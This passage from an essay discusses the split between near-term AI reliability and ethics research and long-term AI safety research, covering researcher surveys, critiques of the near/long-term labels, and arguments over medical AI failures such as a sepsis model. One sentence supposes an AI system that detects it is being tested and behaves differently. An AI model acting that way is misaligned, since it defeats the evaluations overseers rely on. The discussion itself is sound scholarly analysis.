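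The survey puts reliability and alignment researchers in the same technical group, so it doesn't show how often they work together. It does suggest that technical researchers would have trouble working with hospitals. Some interviewees described difficulty reaching medical specialists and patients. Another had a colleague who wanted to return to computational benchmarks, because a few months' work there would give a good result.

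One technical researcher suspected "some prejudice" among AI safety researchers, who thought much of the good work had come from outside traditional universities. Such a prejudice, if it exists, would discourage them from reading academic research on distribution shift.

Bo and colleagues also asked participants to rate four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines broadly agreed on how serious each was. This may be because most of them came through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, which presumably attracts few people who dismiss either concern. Within that group, disagreement about extinction does not seem to explain the low rate of collaboration.

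### The dispute over near-term and long-term work

Some researchers think it is a mistake to expect two separate groups. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) wrote that an "organic continuum" connects present and long-term safety problems, and that people can work on both without tension. They hoped this would reassure researchers who were sceptical of or undecided about long-term concerns.

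Sarma and colleagues' medical example is a system that recommends an unusual treatment plan for reasons nobody can follow. If the patient doesn't respond as the system predicted, doctors may face a situation that human diagnosis would never have produced. A system that people can understand would help here, and Sarma and colleagues think being understandable would also matter in a superintelligent system. The example is hypothetical, like the one in the 2016 agenda.

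They mainly propose repeating important psychology experiments on human values, so that designers don't build AI systems on false findings. This work is useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or never, so it serves both purposes well. Distribution shift is harder to fit into the continuum view, because a method can work on scans from a new hospital and still fail on a system that detects it is being tested, even if a series of intermediate cases connects the two.

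Others object to the labels. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into two camps was a mistake, because the issues are connected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), pointing out that "long-term" can refer to how capable the AI is, or to how far off, uncertain or extreme its effects are, and that these need not go together.

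Their distinction helps with the cases here. One researcher can study a simple agent in a video game, as Langosco and colleagues did, because of an extreme and uncertain risk from much more capable systems, while another studies a large, recent model because of errors it is making in clinics this year. Calling the first project long-term and the second near-term hides the fact that the first used the less capable system. Even with better labels, people would still disagree over priorities, since a funder has to decide how much weight to give an extreme but uncertain risk.

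Critics of long-term research often make that disagreement explicit. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that confrontational ethics papers raise a different objection, that worries about losing control of AI assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. Critics can cite failed hospital models as evidence for this objection, so the failures that Hendrycks hoped would lead researchers towards long-term risk can also persuade them that such risk is far-fetched.

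The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They argue that fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly, partly because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. They give the example of Epic's sepsis model and attribute its poor results in use to its reliance on antibiotic orders. They favor making society more resilient, rather than taking drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

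The example doesn't fit the claim about slow adoption very well. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before Wong and colleagues published their independent test, so a dangerous setting did not prevent fast adoption. The model was also simple, so its errors are weak evidence about the abilities of later systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that hospitals found the fault and Epic replaced the model, which is how people usually deal with faulty technology. That process took several years and depended on researchers being able to compare old alerts with patients' outcomes. It would be less reassuring if the faulty system were an agent competent enough to do serious damage in the meantime.
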